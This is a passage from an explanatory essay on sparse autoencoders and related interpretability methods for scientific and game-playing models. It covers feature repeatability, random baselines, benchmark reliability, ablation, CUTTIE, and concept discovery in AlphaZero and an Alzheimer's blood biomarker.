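ICA can succeed where principal component analysis fails because it uses the shape of the data. If we add a fourth molecule with neither feature and the activation (0, 0, 0), and all four molecules are equally common, the four points form a parallelogram whose sides are the ring vector and the chlorine vector. ICA would find the sides, whereas singular value decomposition returned the diagonals. If the two components instead followed bell curves of equal width, the points could form a round cloud, which has no sides.

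DMA and IMA don't require independence, but they assume that the network doesn't respond to any change in the image that the components don't cause. IMA also needs the relative sizes of the components' effects to vary between images. Otherwise, as Leemann and colleagues point out, "left sky" and "right sky" would explain an image no better than "upper sky" and "lower sky".

DMA recovered every component on artificial images that met its conditions exactly. The next test used pictures of simple shapes, which met the conditions only roughly and in which two properties were correlated. On a scale where 1 means a perfect one-to-one match, DMA scored between 0.51 and 0.75 across four kinds of network and three pairs of properties. DMA or IMA beat the alternatives in 11 of these 12 cases. For a classifier trained on similar images, ICA scored much higher than DMA when the properties were independent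 (0.65 against 0.37) but lower when they were moderately correlated (0.31 against 0.39). The best method therefore depends on how the true concepts relate to one another, which a scientist usually doesn't know.

Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that real data rarely meet the conditions strictly. Two DNA motifs often occupy separate bases, as DMA requires, but GC content overlaps with every motif. Similarly, "aromatic" and "six-membered ring" can share all their atoms. The proofs also cover only as many components as the layer has dimensions, so they don't apply to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with thousands more features than dimensions.

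*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that methods that only reconstruct activations cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together, unless they make further assumptions. An example is aromatic atoms and lower-case letters, which occur together in SMILES.

### Different seeds, different features

Researchers can test uniqueness directly by training an SAE twice with different random seeds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed, which determines the initial weights, and gave both SAEs the same activations in the same order. They then paired features one-to-one across the two SAEs to maximize total similarity. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

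By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on the same layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared 30%. Training more SAEs raised the share of features with a counterpart, but slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

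Many of the unshared features had no clear meaning, but some did. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model's description of it predicted its activations well. Its partner in the other SAE fired on fragments of words. A scientist who trained only one SAE could therefore miss an interpretable feature that would have appeared with another seed.

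Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs with smaller dictionaries, fewer active features per input and longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty also overlapped more than TopK SAEs did. But a smaller dictionary may merge specific concepts, and an L1 penalty makes features too weak. Paulo and Belrose also mention that Marks and colleagues improved TopK SAEs by training two at once and forcing them to align. That should make the features more repeatable, but two SAEs can agree on a poor description if training rewards agreement.

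More data helps too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with one trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% with 5 million activations to 29% with 50 million. The SAE trained on 5 million already reconstructed activations almost as well as the one trained on 500 million, so a low reconstruction loss does not show that the features would stay the same with more data.

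This matters for the SAE that Cohen and colleagues trained on SMI-TED's activations for five million molecules, one per molecule. The 2% figure may not carry over, because their dictionary was smaller than those in the language-model study and their data was molecules rather than text. Still, they could retrain the SAE with several seeds and check whether a feature for the three opioid compounds returns.

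Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a fixed share of the data will eventually match one trained on all of it, provided that training approaches the best possible solution and that this solution is unique. More data therefore can't remove an ambiguity like the one R creates.

That kind of ambiguity may explain much of the disagreement between seeds. Ghosh and colleagues report that Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features carry little information about the model's predictions and together span similar subspaces in different SAEs. In the molecule example, one SAE might return the sides of the parallelogram and another the diagonals. A chemist could then trust that the layer represents rings and chlorine somewhere in that plane, but could not assume that either feature corresponds to a single concept.

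Discarding every unstable feature would be a mistake, though. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, the features that no other seed reproduced were the ones that fired least often, and in biology a rare feature may be the interesting one, like the kinase feature in Boltz-1. Repeatability doesn't prove biological knowledge either, because simple patterns in the input can produce the same features every time.

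### Partly random dictionaries

If a dictionary has tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by luck. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of an SAE's apparent success could be due to such luck. They began with artificial activations in a space of 100 dimensions, each combining an average of about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200. The SAEs had 3,200 features and the right number active, so a perfect dictionary was possible.

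In the more realistic version, the most common direction appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the directions, even though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three types recovered almost none.

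Uneven frequencies help explain the gap between 71% and 7–9%. In this experiment, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all firings, so an SAE can reconstruct a lot by learning those alone. The artificial space is also more crowded, with 20 active directions in 100 dimensions, than the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues compared most closely on Gemma-2-2B, which had 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions. But the artificial directions occurred independently, which should make them easier to separate. Finding the right directions in a real layer could therefore be easier or harder, but the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct well even when most of its dictionary is wrong.

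Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with partly random ones on Gemma-2-2B. One baseline had a random decoder that never changed, and another had a random encoder. In a third, training could adjust each decoder direction as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at or above 0.8. The table shows the results for one type of SAE. Probing measures how well the single best feature identifies a labelled property of a text, such as its language.

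| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A language model also described features and used the descriptions to predict which texts would activate them. Its accuracy averaged 0.90 for the trained SAE and about 0.87 for the one whose decoder stayed near its random starting values, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

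These results are a serious warning about the scores, but a direction "near its random start" may have learned more than that phrase suggests. For example, a direction could be 0.8 of its random starting vector plus 0.6 of a real feature's direction. Its cosine similarity with the real feature would then be about 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions in a layer of this size. The encoder was also free to learn, and both the descriptions and the probing test depend on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. The random encoder is a harsher control, and it did clearly worse overall, although about 30% of its features still had description scores above 0.7.

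The trained SAEs usually outperformed the baselines. Across 30 comparisons, they were significantly better at explaining variance in all 30, at probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. Korznikov and colleagues rightly describe their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs. A description score of 0.90 is much less impressive when a half-random dictionary scores 0.87.

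### How reliable the benchmarks are

Small differences between SAEs are meaningful only if the benchmark is stable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE benchmarks for language models. He repeated each test on an unchanged SAE, tracked the scores during training, and checked some of the scores on artificial activations, where the quality of the dictionary is known.

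Two tests that delete features failed badly. In one, Spurious Correlation Removal, a researcher trains a classifier on biased examples, such as texts in which every doctor is male, and then deletes the features linked to gender. The score measures how much of the bias disappears. On artificial activations with the standard setting, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When the test deleted 500 features, better dictionaries tended to get lower scores, with a rank correlation of −0.64.

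The other test, Targeted Probe Perturbation, deletes the features that matter most for recognising one class and checks whether other classes can still be recognised. At the test's standard setting, the score was almost uncorrelated with how closely the dictionary matched the true directions. With 500 features deleted, scores on both tests fell as SAEs trained for longer.

The most reliable test was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Repeating it on the same SAE changed the score by only about 0.2%. Even with this test, it was hard to tell similar SAEs apart, and on several other measures, the best of four designs was different for each of three training seeds. Description scores were fairly stable. For the SAE that Chanin examined, a difference between two single runs was reliable if it was at least about 0.016. The gap between 0.90 and 0.87 in the previous experiment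 is therefore probably real, although that experiment used a different SAE and test setup.

### The same checks on scientific models

Most of this evidence comes from artificial data and language models. Some comes from scientific models, including the results from three seeds for Boltz-1 and the finding that random directions beat SAE features at detecting amides in SMILES strings. Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and found that the matches to complex protein concepts disappeared. For language models, Korznikov and colleagues cite a less reassuring finding by Heap and colleagues, that SAEs produce features even when the model's weights are random.

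Shuffling the model's weights doesn't show whether training the SAE added much, because a random dictionary might extract the same information from the intact model. A protein researcher could check this by giving an SAE for ESM-2 a random encoder and the usual 10,240 features, then counting how many of the 143 SwissProt concepts it matches. The result would also show how many of the extra matches come simply from having more features than neurons.

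This test would be stricter with SwissProt annotations than with descriptions written by a language model. A description test often includes as many active as inactive examples, so guessing is right half the time. An annotation may apply to only 1% of residues, so a random direction is unlikely to identify those residues with an F1 above 0.5 unless the layer represents the property very clearly.

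### Removing a feature or adding more of it

A feature can be repeatable and better than chance even though the network ignores it. To test whether the network uses it, a researcher changes the feature and runs the remaining layers. Ablation removes it, and steering adds more of it:

ablation: a′ = a − zⱼdⱼ

steering: a′ = a + s dⱼ

Here a is the original activation, zⱼ is the feature's strength, dⱼ is its decoder direction, and s is the amount the researcher chooses to add. Both formulas edit the original activation, not the SAE's reconstruction. This keeps whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so reconstruction errors don't get mixed up with the feature's effect.

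Suppose a ring feature has a strength of 3 and the direction (1, 0), and a molecule's activation is (3, 4). If the output is the first neuron plus twice the second, ablating the feature lowers the output from 11 to 8, so the feature contributed 3 to this prediction.

Ablation can miss a feature that has a backup. Suppose two neurons both detect rings and the output is the larger of their activations. If a molecule gives both neurons an activation of 2, setting either one to zero leaves the output at 2, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0. Kendiukhov's test on Geneformer removed features one at a time, so it could have missed such effects. Removing features in groups helps, but the groups have to be more specific than the weights that Graziani and colleagues set to zero.

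A large effect can also mislead, because pushing an activation far enough in almost any direction changes the output. The researcher should therefore compare the feature's effect with that of random directions of the same length and check that unrelated predictions stay the same. In Simon and Zou's collagen experiment, the features for glycine in general were a particularly good control.

Causal editing, the last column in the table of random baselines, is a more ambitious version of this test. A researcher tries to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. To turn Paris into a city in Japan, a program learns which feature strengths to copy from Tokyo. Success shows that the selected features can together produce the change, but not that each one represents a concept, because many nearly random directions can add up to the right change.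 That probably explains why the SAE whose decoder stayed near its random start scored as well as the trained one.

A scientist who already has examples of a concept may not need an SAE to steer a model. Chanin cites Wu and colleagues, who found that steering language models with SAE features worked less well than steering with a difference of means. Ablation can still be useful even though the two deletion benchmarks failed. Those benchmarks combine many deletions into one score for ranking SAEs, whereas a biologist can remove one zinc feature and check directly whether predictions change only at zinc sites.

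### CUTTIE

Testing hundreds of neurons or features creates a multiple-testing problem, and correlations among them make it worse. If ten neurons detect the same motif, each adds little information once the other nine are known, so separate tests may miss them all. CUTTIE, the procedure in *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing*, tests groups of neurons before individual ones. It arranges a layer's neurons in a tree, with the whole layer at the top, clusters of correlated neurons below it and single neurons at the bottom.

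For each cluster, the program tests whether its neurons carry information about the measured outcome that the rest of the layer lacks. It predicts both the outcome and the cluster's scores from the other neurons, then checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. In a layer of M neurons, a cluster of size |C| passes if its parent has passed and

p ≤ α × |C| / M

where α is the accepted probability of making any false discovery in the layer. With 100 neurons and α = 0.05, the thresholds are as follows.

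| Cluster size | Largest p-value that passes |
|---|---|
| 100 (whole layer) | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.0005 |

The limit holds because every false discovery must start at an uninformative cluster whose parent is informative, or at the top of the tree. These starting clusters never overlap, so their sizes add up to at most 100 and their thresholds to at most 0.05. Enforcing this limit is stricter than controlling the false-discovery rate.

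CUTTIE can score a neuron by its activations or its relevance. Activations show whether the neuron contains information about the outcome. Relevance scores, which trace a prediction back through the network, also reflect whether the network uses the neuron.

The researchers tested this distinction on artificial DNA with 32 inserted motifs, each detected by one neuron. Half of the motifs affected the outcome, and the network used half of the neurons, including eight whose motifs had no effect. With activations, CUTTIE found neurons whose motifs affected the outcome, whether or not the network used them. With relevance scores, it found only neurons that the network used and whose motifs affected the outcome. The false discovery rate stayed close to 5% in every version of the simulation. When neurons were instead chosen by highest score, the selection almost always included a wrong one.

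CUTTIE needed at least about 2,000 sequences to identify single neurons reliably. When two neurons detected motifs that usually occurred together, it could often identify the pair with far fewer sequences than it needed to identify either neuron individually.

The researchers then applied CUTTIE with relevance scores to a network that predicts how accessible DNA is in 12 cell types of the zebrafish embryo. CUTTIE selected 112 of the 352 neurons in five layers, with the chance of any false discovery limited to 2.5%. Several patterns in the first layer matched transcription factors with known roles in the relevant cells, such as GATA2 in endoderm and TP73 in epidermal cells. Motifs for SOX factors were common among neurons linked to neural cell types. The network was given no motif information in training, so these matches are good evidence that it learned real regulatory patterns.

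The error limit applies to the choice of neurons, not to the names of their motifs, which come from a separate comparison with a database. The limit also depends on the test sequences being independent, but stretches of one genome are only approximately independent. CUTTIE looked for differences between cell types, so it could have missed a motif that opens DNA equally in all 12 cell types.

A more important restriction is that CUTTIE compares neurons with the measured outcome as well as the prediction. If the network relies on a misleading shortcut, the test is designed to leave out the neuron that represents it, even though a user would want to know about it. Ablation is better for finding such shortcuts because it measures a neuron's effect on the prediction, whether or not the prediction is right.

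CUTTIE has so far tested individual neurons, and the researchers suggest extending it to directions in latent space. SAE features would be a natural choice, but a large dictionary often splits one concept among several similar features. CUTTIE might then identify the group but not which feature in it matters, and a biologist would have to name the group as a whole.

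## From an unnamed feature to new scientific knowledge

A feature can reappear with new random seeds, outperform a random dictionary and change the network's predictions, yet match nothing scientists have named. It might be a discovery, but there are several more ordinary explanations. Researchers should check those first because they are usually easier to test.

### What an unnamed feature might be

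| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Training artefact | the feature doesn't return when someone retrains the sparse autoencoder (SAE) |
| Batch effect | the feature follows the laboratory, plate or date, and the difference vanishes within a batch |
| Blend of known concepts | known concepts together predict the feature's strength on new inputs |
| Missing annotation | another database or an experiment finds a known property where the label is absent |
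| New concept | the other explanations fail, and the feature predicts a measurement that nobody used to find it |

The first observation is the least decisive, because a rare but real feature may also fail to reappear. Batch effects are easier to recognise if the researcher has kept good records. Suppose a microscope study spreads 100 treated and 100 untreated cells over two plates.

| | Treated cells | Untreated cells |
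|---|---|---|
| Plate 1 | 90 | 10 |
| Plate 2 | 10 | 90 |

Suppose 90% of the treated cells and 10% of the untreated ones are on plate 1, and the rest are on plate 2. A feature that fires on every cell from plate 1 and none from plate 2 will seem to respond strongly to the treatment, even though it doesn't distinguish treated from untreated cells within either plate. If all the treated cells had been on plate 1 and all the untreated ones on plate 2, no analysis could show whether the feature responds to the treatment or to the plate, and the biologist would have to repeat the experiment.

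To test whether an unnamed feature is a blend of known concepts, a researcher can try to predict its strength from those concepts. If a protein feature has a strength of 3 at zinc-binding residues outside helices, 2 elsewhere in helices and 5 at zinc-binding residues in helices, the two known concepts explain it completely. The prediction must also work on proteins that weren't used to fit it. A feature that is active only at zinc-binding residues in helices would also combine known concepts, but the combination might be useful. Similarly, chemists treat the amide as a concept in its own right, although they can describe it as a carbonyl group bonded to a nitrogen.

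When an annotation is missing, the concept is known but the database doesn't record it for a particular input. For Simon and Zou's Nudix feature in ESM-2, InterPro lists the motif that SwissProt lacks. This confirms the feature from outside the SAE, but it also means the motif was already known. If no database had the label, a biochemist could test some of the unlabelled sites where the feature fires, along with similar sites where it doesn't. The comparison sites matter because a feature that fires on histidines will fire at some zinc sites by chance.

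Ruling out other explanations is weak evidence that a feature represents a new concept, since nobody can check it against everything that scientists know. A successful prediction is better evidence. For example, a feature found without any data on heat resistance might predict which proteins survive heating. Even then, the feature might only mark proteins from a group of heat-loving organisms, so the prediction should also hold among proteins from related species.

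### The case for SAEs as discovery tools

SAEs have done badly in several comparisons with simpler methods. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that those comparisons tested SAEs on the wrong kind of task. In each one, the researchers named a concept in advance and used the SAE to detect it or to steer a model towards it. Kantamneni and colleagues, for instance, used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than those trained on the language model's own activations, even when examples were scarce or mislabelled. Wu and colleagues tested how well different methods detected 500 concepts, and four simpler methods beat the SAE.

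Peng and colleagues explain the detection results by noting that an SAE only reconstructs the activations, so its features contain less information about a concept than the activations do. For a user who already has labelled examples, the SAE offers no benefit to offset that loss, but someone who doesn't know which concept to look for has no examples to train a classifier on, and an SAE at least gives her a list of candidates.

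Their main evidence is a study by Movva, one of the position paper's authors, and colleagues, which used news headlines with known engagement levels. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe those features. Each description became a hypothesis of the form "headlines that mention this get more engagement". This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or grouping the headlines by topic, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

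The position paper's best argument is that an unreliable feature does limited harm when it is used only to suggest hypotheses. If a feature suggests that surprising headlines attract readers, a researcher can label headlines for surprise and measure the correlation with readership without the SAE. If the feature was misleading, the correlation will be weak and she can drop the idea. Someone who uses the same feature as a detector, however, gets a wrong answer whenever it misfires. Testing hypotheses also can't recover concepts that the SAE failed to isolate, because those concepts never become hypotheses.

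The argument is harder to apply to ill-defined concepts. By "unknown", Peng and colleagues mean that the researcher couldn't have said in advance which concept would answer her question. The concept itself may be familiar, as surprise is. They also define a concept by its description in ordinary language. The check on headlines depends on that description, so it wouldn't work for a DNA pattern that has no description, because nobody could label DNA for it.

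A geneticist could describe an unnamed motif with a rule instead of a name, which would make it testable without the SAE. She could align the sequences on which the feature fires, count the bases at each position, and search new genomes with the resulting position weight matrix. This would be harder for a feature of whole cells, where there may be no short pattern to extract.

### The model and the world

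In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) make a more basic objection, that interpretability research is about interpreting "the *model*, not the *world*". A network trained to predict does not have to represent the mechanism behind the data if something else predicts equally well.

In a study of planetary orbits by Vafa and colleagues, models predicted the planets' paths accurately but had not learned Newtonian mechanics. A planet repeats nearly the same ellipse, so a model could predict its position from the shape of the path without representing gravity. A physicist who examined such a model might find features for ellipses, but these would not help predict the planet's path after a passing star pulled it off course.

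Posner and colleagues also cite two studies of single-cell models. One found that attention patterns reflect which genes are active together rather than which genes control others. The other found that foundation models don't yet beat simpler methods at predicting the effect of changing a gene. The second result is particularly useful because it doesn't depend on an SAE. Kendiukhov's test may simply have missed regulation in Geneformer, but a model that can't predict the effects of interventions probably has little regulatory knowledge.

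A model can make correct predictions about normal cells and still be wrong about what happens when a gene is silenced. Suppose gene C switches on both A and B, so that A and B both have an activity of 10 when C is on and 0 when it is off. A network can predict B perfectly by copying A, and an SAE might find a feature for "A and B active". The feature correctly describes the network and normal cells. But if a biologist silences A while C is on, the network will predict 0 for B although B's actual activity will still be 10, an error that data from unaltered cells would never reveal.

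The gap should be smaller when the training data include the results of interventions, which may partly explain the better results with proteins. A mutation that destroys an essential binding site tends to disappear from a species, so protein sequences record the outcomes of a huge number of natural experiments. Posner and colleagues themselves count the binding sites and structural motifs that SAEs found in ESM-2 as successes.

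They nevertheless conclude that researchers can't simply extract explanatory structure after training and must encourage it during training. They propose a design called a mechanistic world model, which builds its predictions from reusable mechanisms. The orbit study shows that good predictions don't guarantee a good explanation, but it doesn't show that extraction always fails, and the protein results suggest that it sometimes works. A user can't tell which case applies from the features alone.

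Supporters of feature discovery can accept most of this objection and treat each feature as a hypothesis. The experiment then tests the world directly, and the model matters only as the source of the idea. Features are useful if they hold up more often than ideas from other sources. If 5 of 100 features lead to a confirmed effect, compared with 1 of 100 guesses by an expert, the features are worth having even though 95 of them were wrong. The headline study made this sort of comparison, and a biologist would need a similar one before spending money on laboratory tests.

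### What AlphaZero learned

In chess, researchers can look for new concepts in a network that plays better than human experts. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so its concepts can't have come from human games or labels.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* first looked for known concepts and found that many could be read from the network's activations. It then applied non-negative factorisation to activations from 10,000 positions, with 36 factors for each of the network's 20 blocks of layers. Some of the 720 factors had a clear meaning. One in the third block counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, and others traced possible diagonal moves. Most factors in the later blocks remained unexplained.

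An unexplained factor isn't necessarily a new chess concept. The researchers suggest that they may have chosen the wrong number of factors, or that the network doesn't always store information about a square at the matching place in the layer. A factor may also be too complex to understand without looking at earlier layers. They add that even a plausible interpretation isn't definitive until someone tests it quantitatively, ideally by changing the position on the board.

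In another part of the study, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, compared versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He saw 100 games from each pairing but none of the quantitative results. He thought AlphaZero first clearly improved at judging the value of pieces, and later at judging king safety. The network's evaluations showed a similar order, with material important early and king safety later. An expert can therefore recognise from examples alone what a network has learned, at least when the expert already has a word for it.

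Even in chess, the move a network rates highest may not reflect a fact about the game. Researchers trained AlphaZero four times and compared the networks' replies to a common opening, the Ruy Lopez. Two networks gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave it less than 8% and gave a traditional pawn move a higher probability. In theory, the two replies are about equally good, so a feature for "play the Berlin" would reflect a particular training run. Still, human players had long considered the Berlin slightly inferior until Kramnik adopted it at the highest level, so a player who took the first two networks seriously before then would have learned that it was better than people thought.

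Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report that human concepts also become harder to read in the deeper layers of a different chess network. Accuracy for concepts such as control of the centre fell from up to 85% in the early layers to 50–65% in the deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". Another possibility is that these layers discard information that is no longer needed to choose a move.

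### Teaching grandmasters without a name

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find concepts in AlphaZero that people didn't have and then teach people those concepts. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse lines from its search. They then used optimisation to look for a vector with few non-zero entries that scored the preferred line higher than the worse ones.

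The journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), compares searching the enormous number of possible vectors to looking for a needle in a haystack. Schut and colleagues therefore used two filters. For the first, they trained a weaker version of the network on positions that exemplified a vector, and kept the vector only if the weaker network then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. This removed vectors that don't represent anything a learner can generalise. The second tested novelty by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games described the vector better than patterns from human games did.

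Four grandmasters then solved positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions, and all four improved. Nobody had to name or define the concepts, because the grandmasters learned them from examples, much as a TCAV user specifies a concept by supplying examples of it.

This is the most direct evidence that people can learn something from a discovered concept, but only four grandmasters took part. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse, there would have been a 1 in 16 chance that all four improved. The paper's main text also describes no control group, so practice or growing familiarity with AlphaZero's style could explain some of the gain. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test. If the first group still improved more, the difference could be attributed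 to the particular concepts.

The novelty filter may also let through ideas that players already understand but seldom get to use, because it compares a vector with patterns in recorded games. Grandmasters' surprise at a move is some further evidence of novelty, but an unusual application of a familiar principle could also surprise them.

### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

In biology, the most ambitious claim concerns a biomarker, a measurable sign of disease. Prima Mente, an AI neuroscience company, trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA and methylation, a chemical mark that helps regulate genes. It used the model to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Goodfire, an interpretability company, then examined how the model did this and published the results in January 2026.

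According to Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, the team expected methylation to matter most, based on earlier research. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of Pleiades and traced the classifier's predictions back to its features. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with DNA fragment length.

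Fragment length has a known biological meaning. DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, with about 147 bases on each spool, or 167 including the linking DNA. Cuts between the spools therefore tend to leave fragments of about 167 bases, and researchers already use changes in these lengths to look for cancer. Goodfire says that nobody had systematically applied them to Alzheimer's disease. The features thus revealed a familiar concept where it was not expected, which counts as a discovery in Peng and colleagues' sense even though the concept is not new.

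To test the idea without Pleiades, the team computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 genomic regions, giving 2,478 candidate inputs. They repeatedly resampled their 81 training participants, about half of whom had the disease, and kept the 11 inputs that a selection program chose in at least 90% of the samples. They then tested a simple classifier on 25 people from a different cohort. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random patient gets a higher score than a random person without the disease, with 0.5 expected from guessing.

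| Inputs to the classifier | Area | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length probably works better than guessing, since its interval lies above 0.5. It is much less certain that length works better than methylation. The intervals overlap widely, and both come from the same 25 people. The team could test whether length works better by resampling those people and calculating the difference between the two areas each time.

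Fragment length could also reflect how the clinics handled the blood. If a sample stands too long before processing, blood cells break down and add long pieces of DNA. The team reduced this risk by ranking the regions within each person, so a change that lengthened every fragment equally would have no effect. Testing a second cohort also helps, because a peculiarity in how the first clinic handled samples should not predict disease at another. Goodfire still acknowledges that the signal may come from a confounder rather than the disease.

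The same classifier scored 0.51 on a Parkinson's dataset, which the team takes as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. It could also have failed because that dataset used different samples or sequencing. Testing it on blood from Alzheimer's patients, processed the same way as the Parkinson's samples, would distinguish between these explanations.

The second cohort provides independent data, but the team that proposed the biomarker also ran the test, and Goodfire presents Prima Mente as a customer. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. That claim is premature because the test included only 25 people. Goodfire's more modest term, "hypothesis triage", fits the evidence better, and the post says that validation in larger cohorts is under way. The trade publication GEN reports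 that Prima Mente is also running studies that follow people over time, which could show whether fragment lengths change before symptoms appear.

It is also unclear how much the SAE contributed. Simple classifiers had already shown that Pleiades encodes both methylation and fragment length. The SAE helped identify which of them the disease classifier relied on most, but the team could have learned much the same by altering the input fragments' lengths and measuring how the predictions changed.

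### Why chess is an easier test

A strong chess program can evaluate a grandmaster's move within seconds, and researchers can repeat this for thousands of positions. The evaluation is usually an estimate, but it is more accurate than a grandmaster's own. Testing a biomarker, by contrast, takes blood samples, reliable diagnoses and perhaps years of follow-up, and testing a proposed binding site takes at least one experiment.

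The gap between the model and the world is also smaller in chess. The rules define the game completely, and AlphaZero trains under the same rules that people follow in a tournament. It can test a move by playing it out, whereas a model trained on blood samples has only a laboratory's record of what happened to those patients. Faulty microscopes and missing annotations can also distort scientific data, a problem that doesn't arise in chess.

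Chess also has an agreed measure of success, so a concept is useful if it helps someone win. A biologist with an unnamed feature must first decide what the feature should predict, and a feature that fails to predict one disease may still matter for another.

Biologists could still borrow the design of the grandmaster study. In the microscopy work, a feature appeared to separate cells affected by the loss of certain genes from cells that had escaped the effect. A researcher could show pathologists examples of cells on which such a feature is strong or weak, without describing the difference. She could then ask them to sort new images into treated and untreated, and compare their accuracy with that of pathologists who had studied random examples. The right answers would come from the treatment records, so the test would be nearly as quick as the one in chess. It would show whether experts can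 learn and use the pattern, but explaining why the cells look that way would still take laboratory work.
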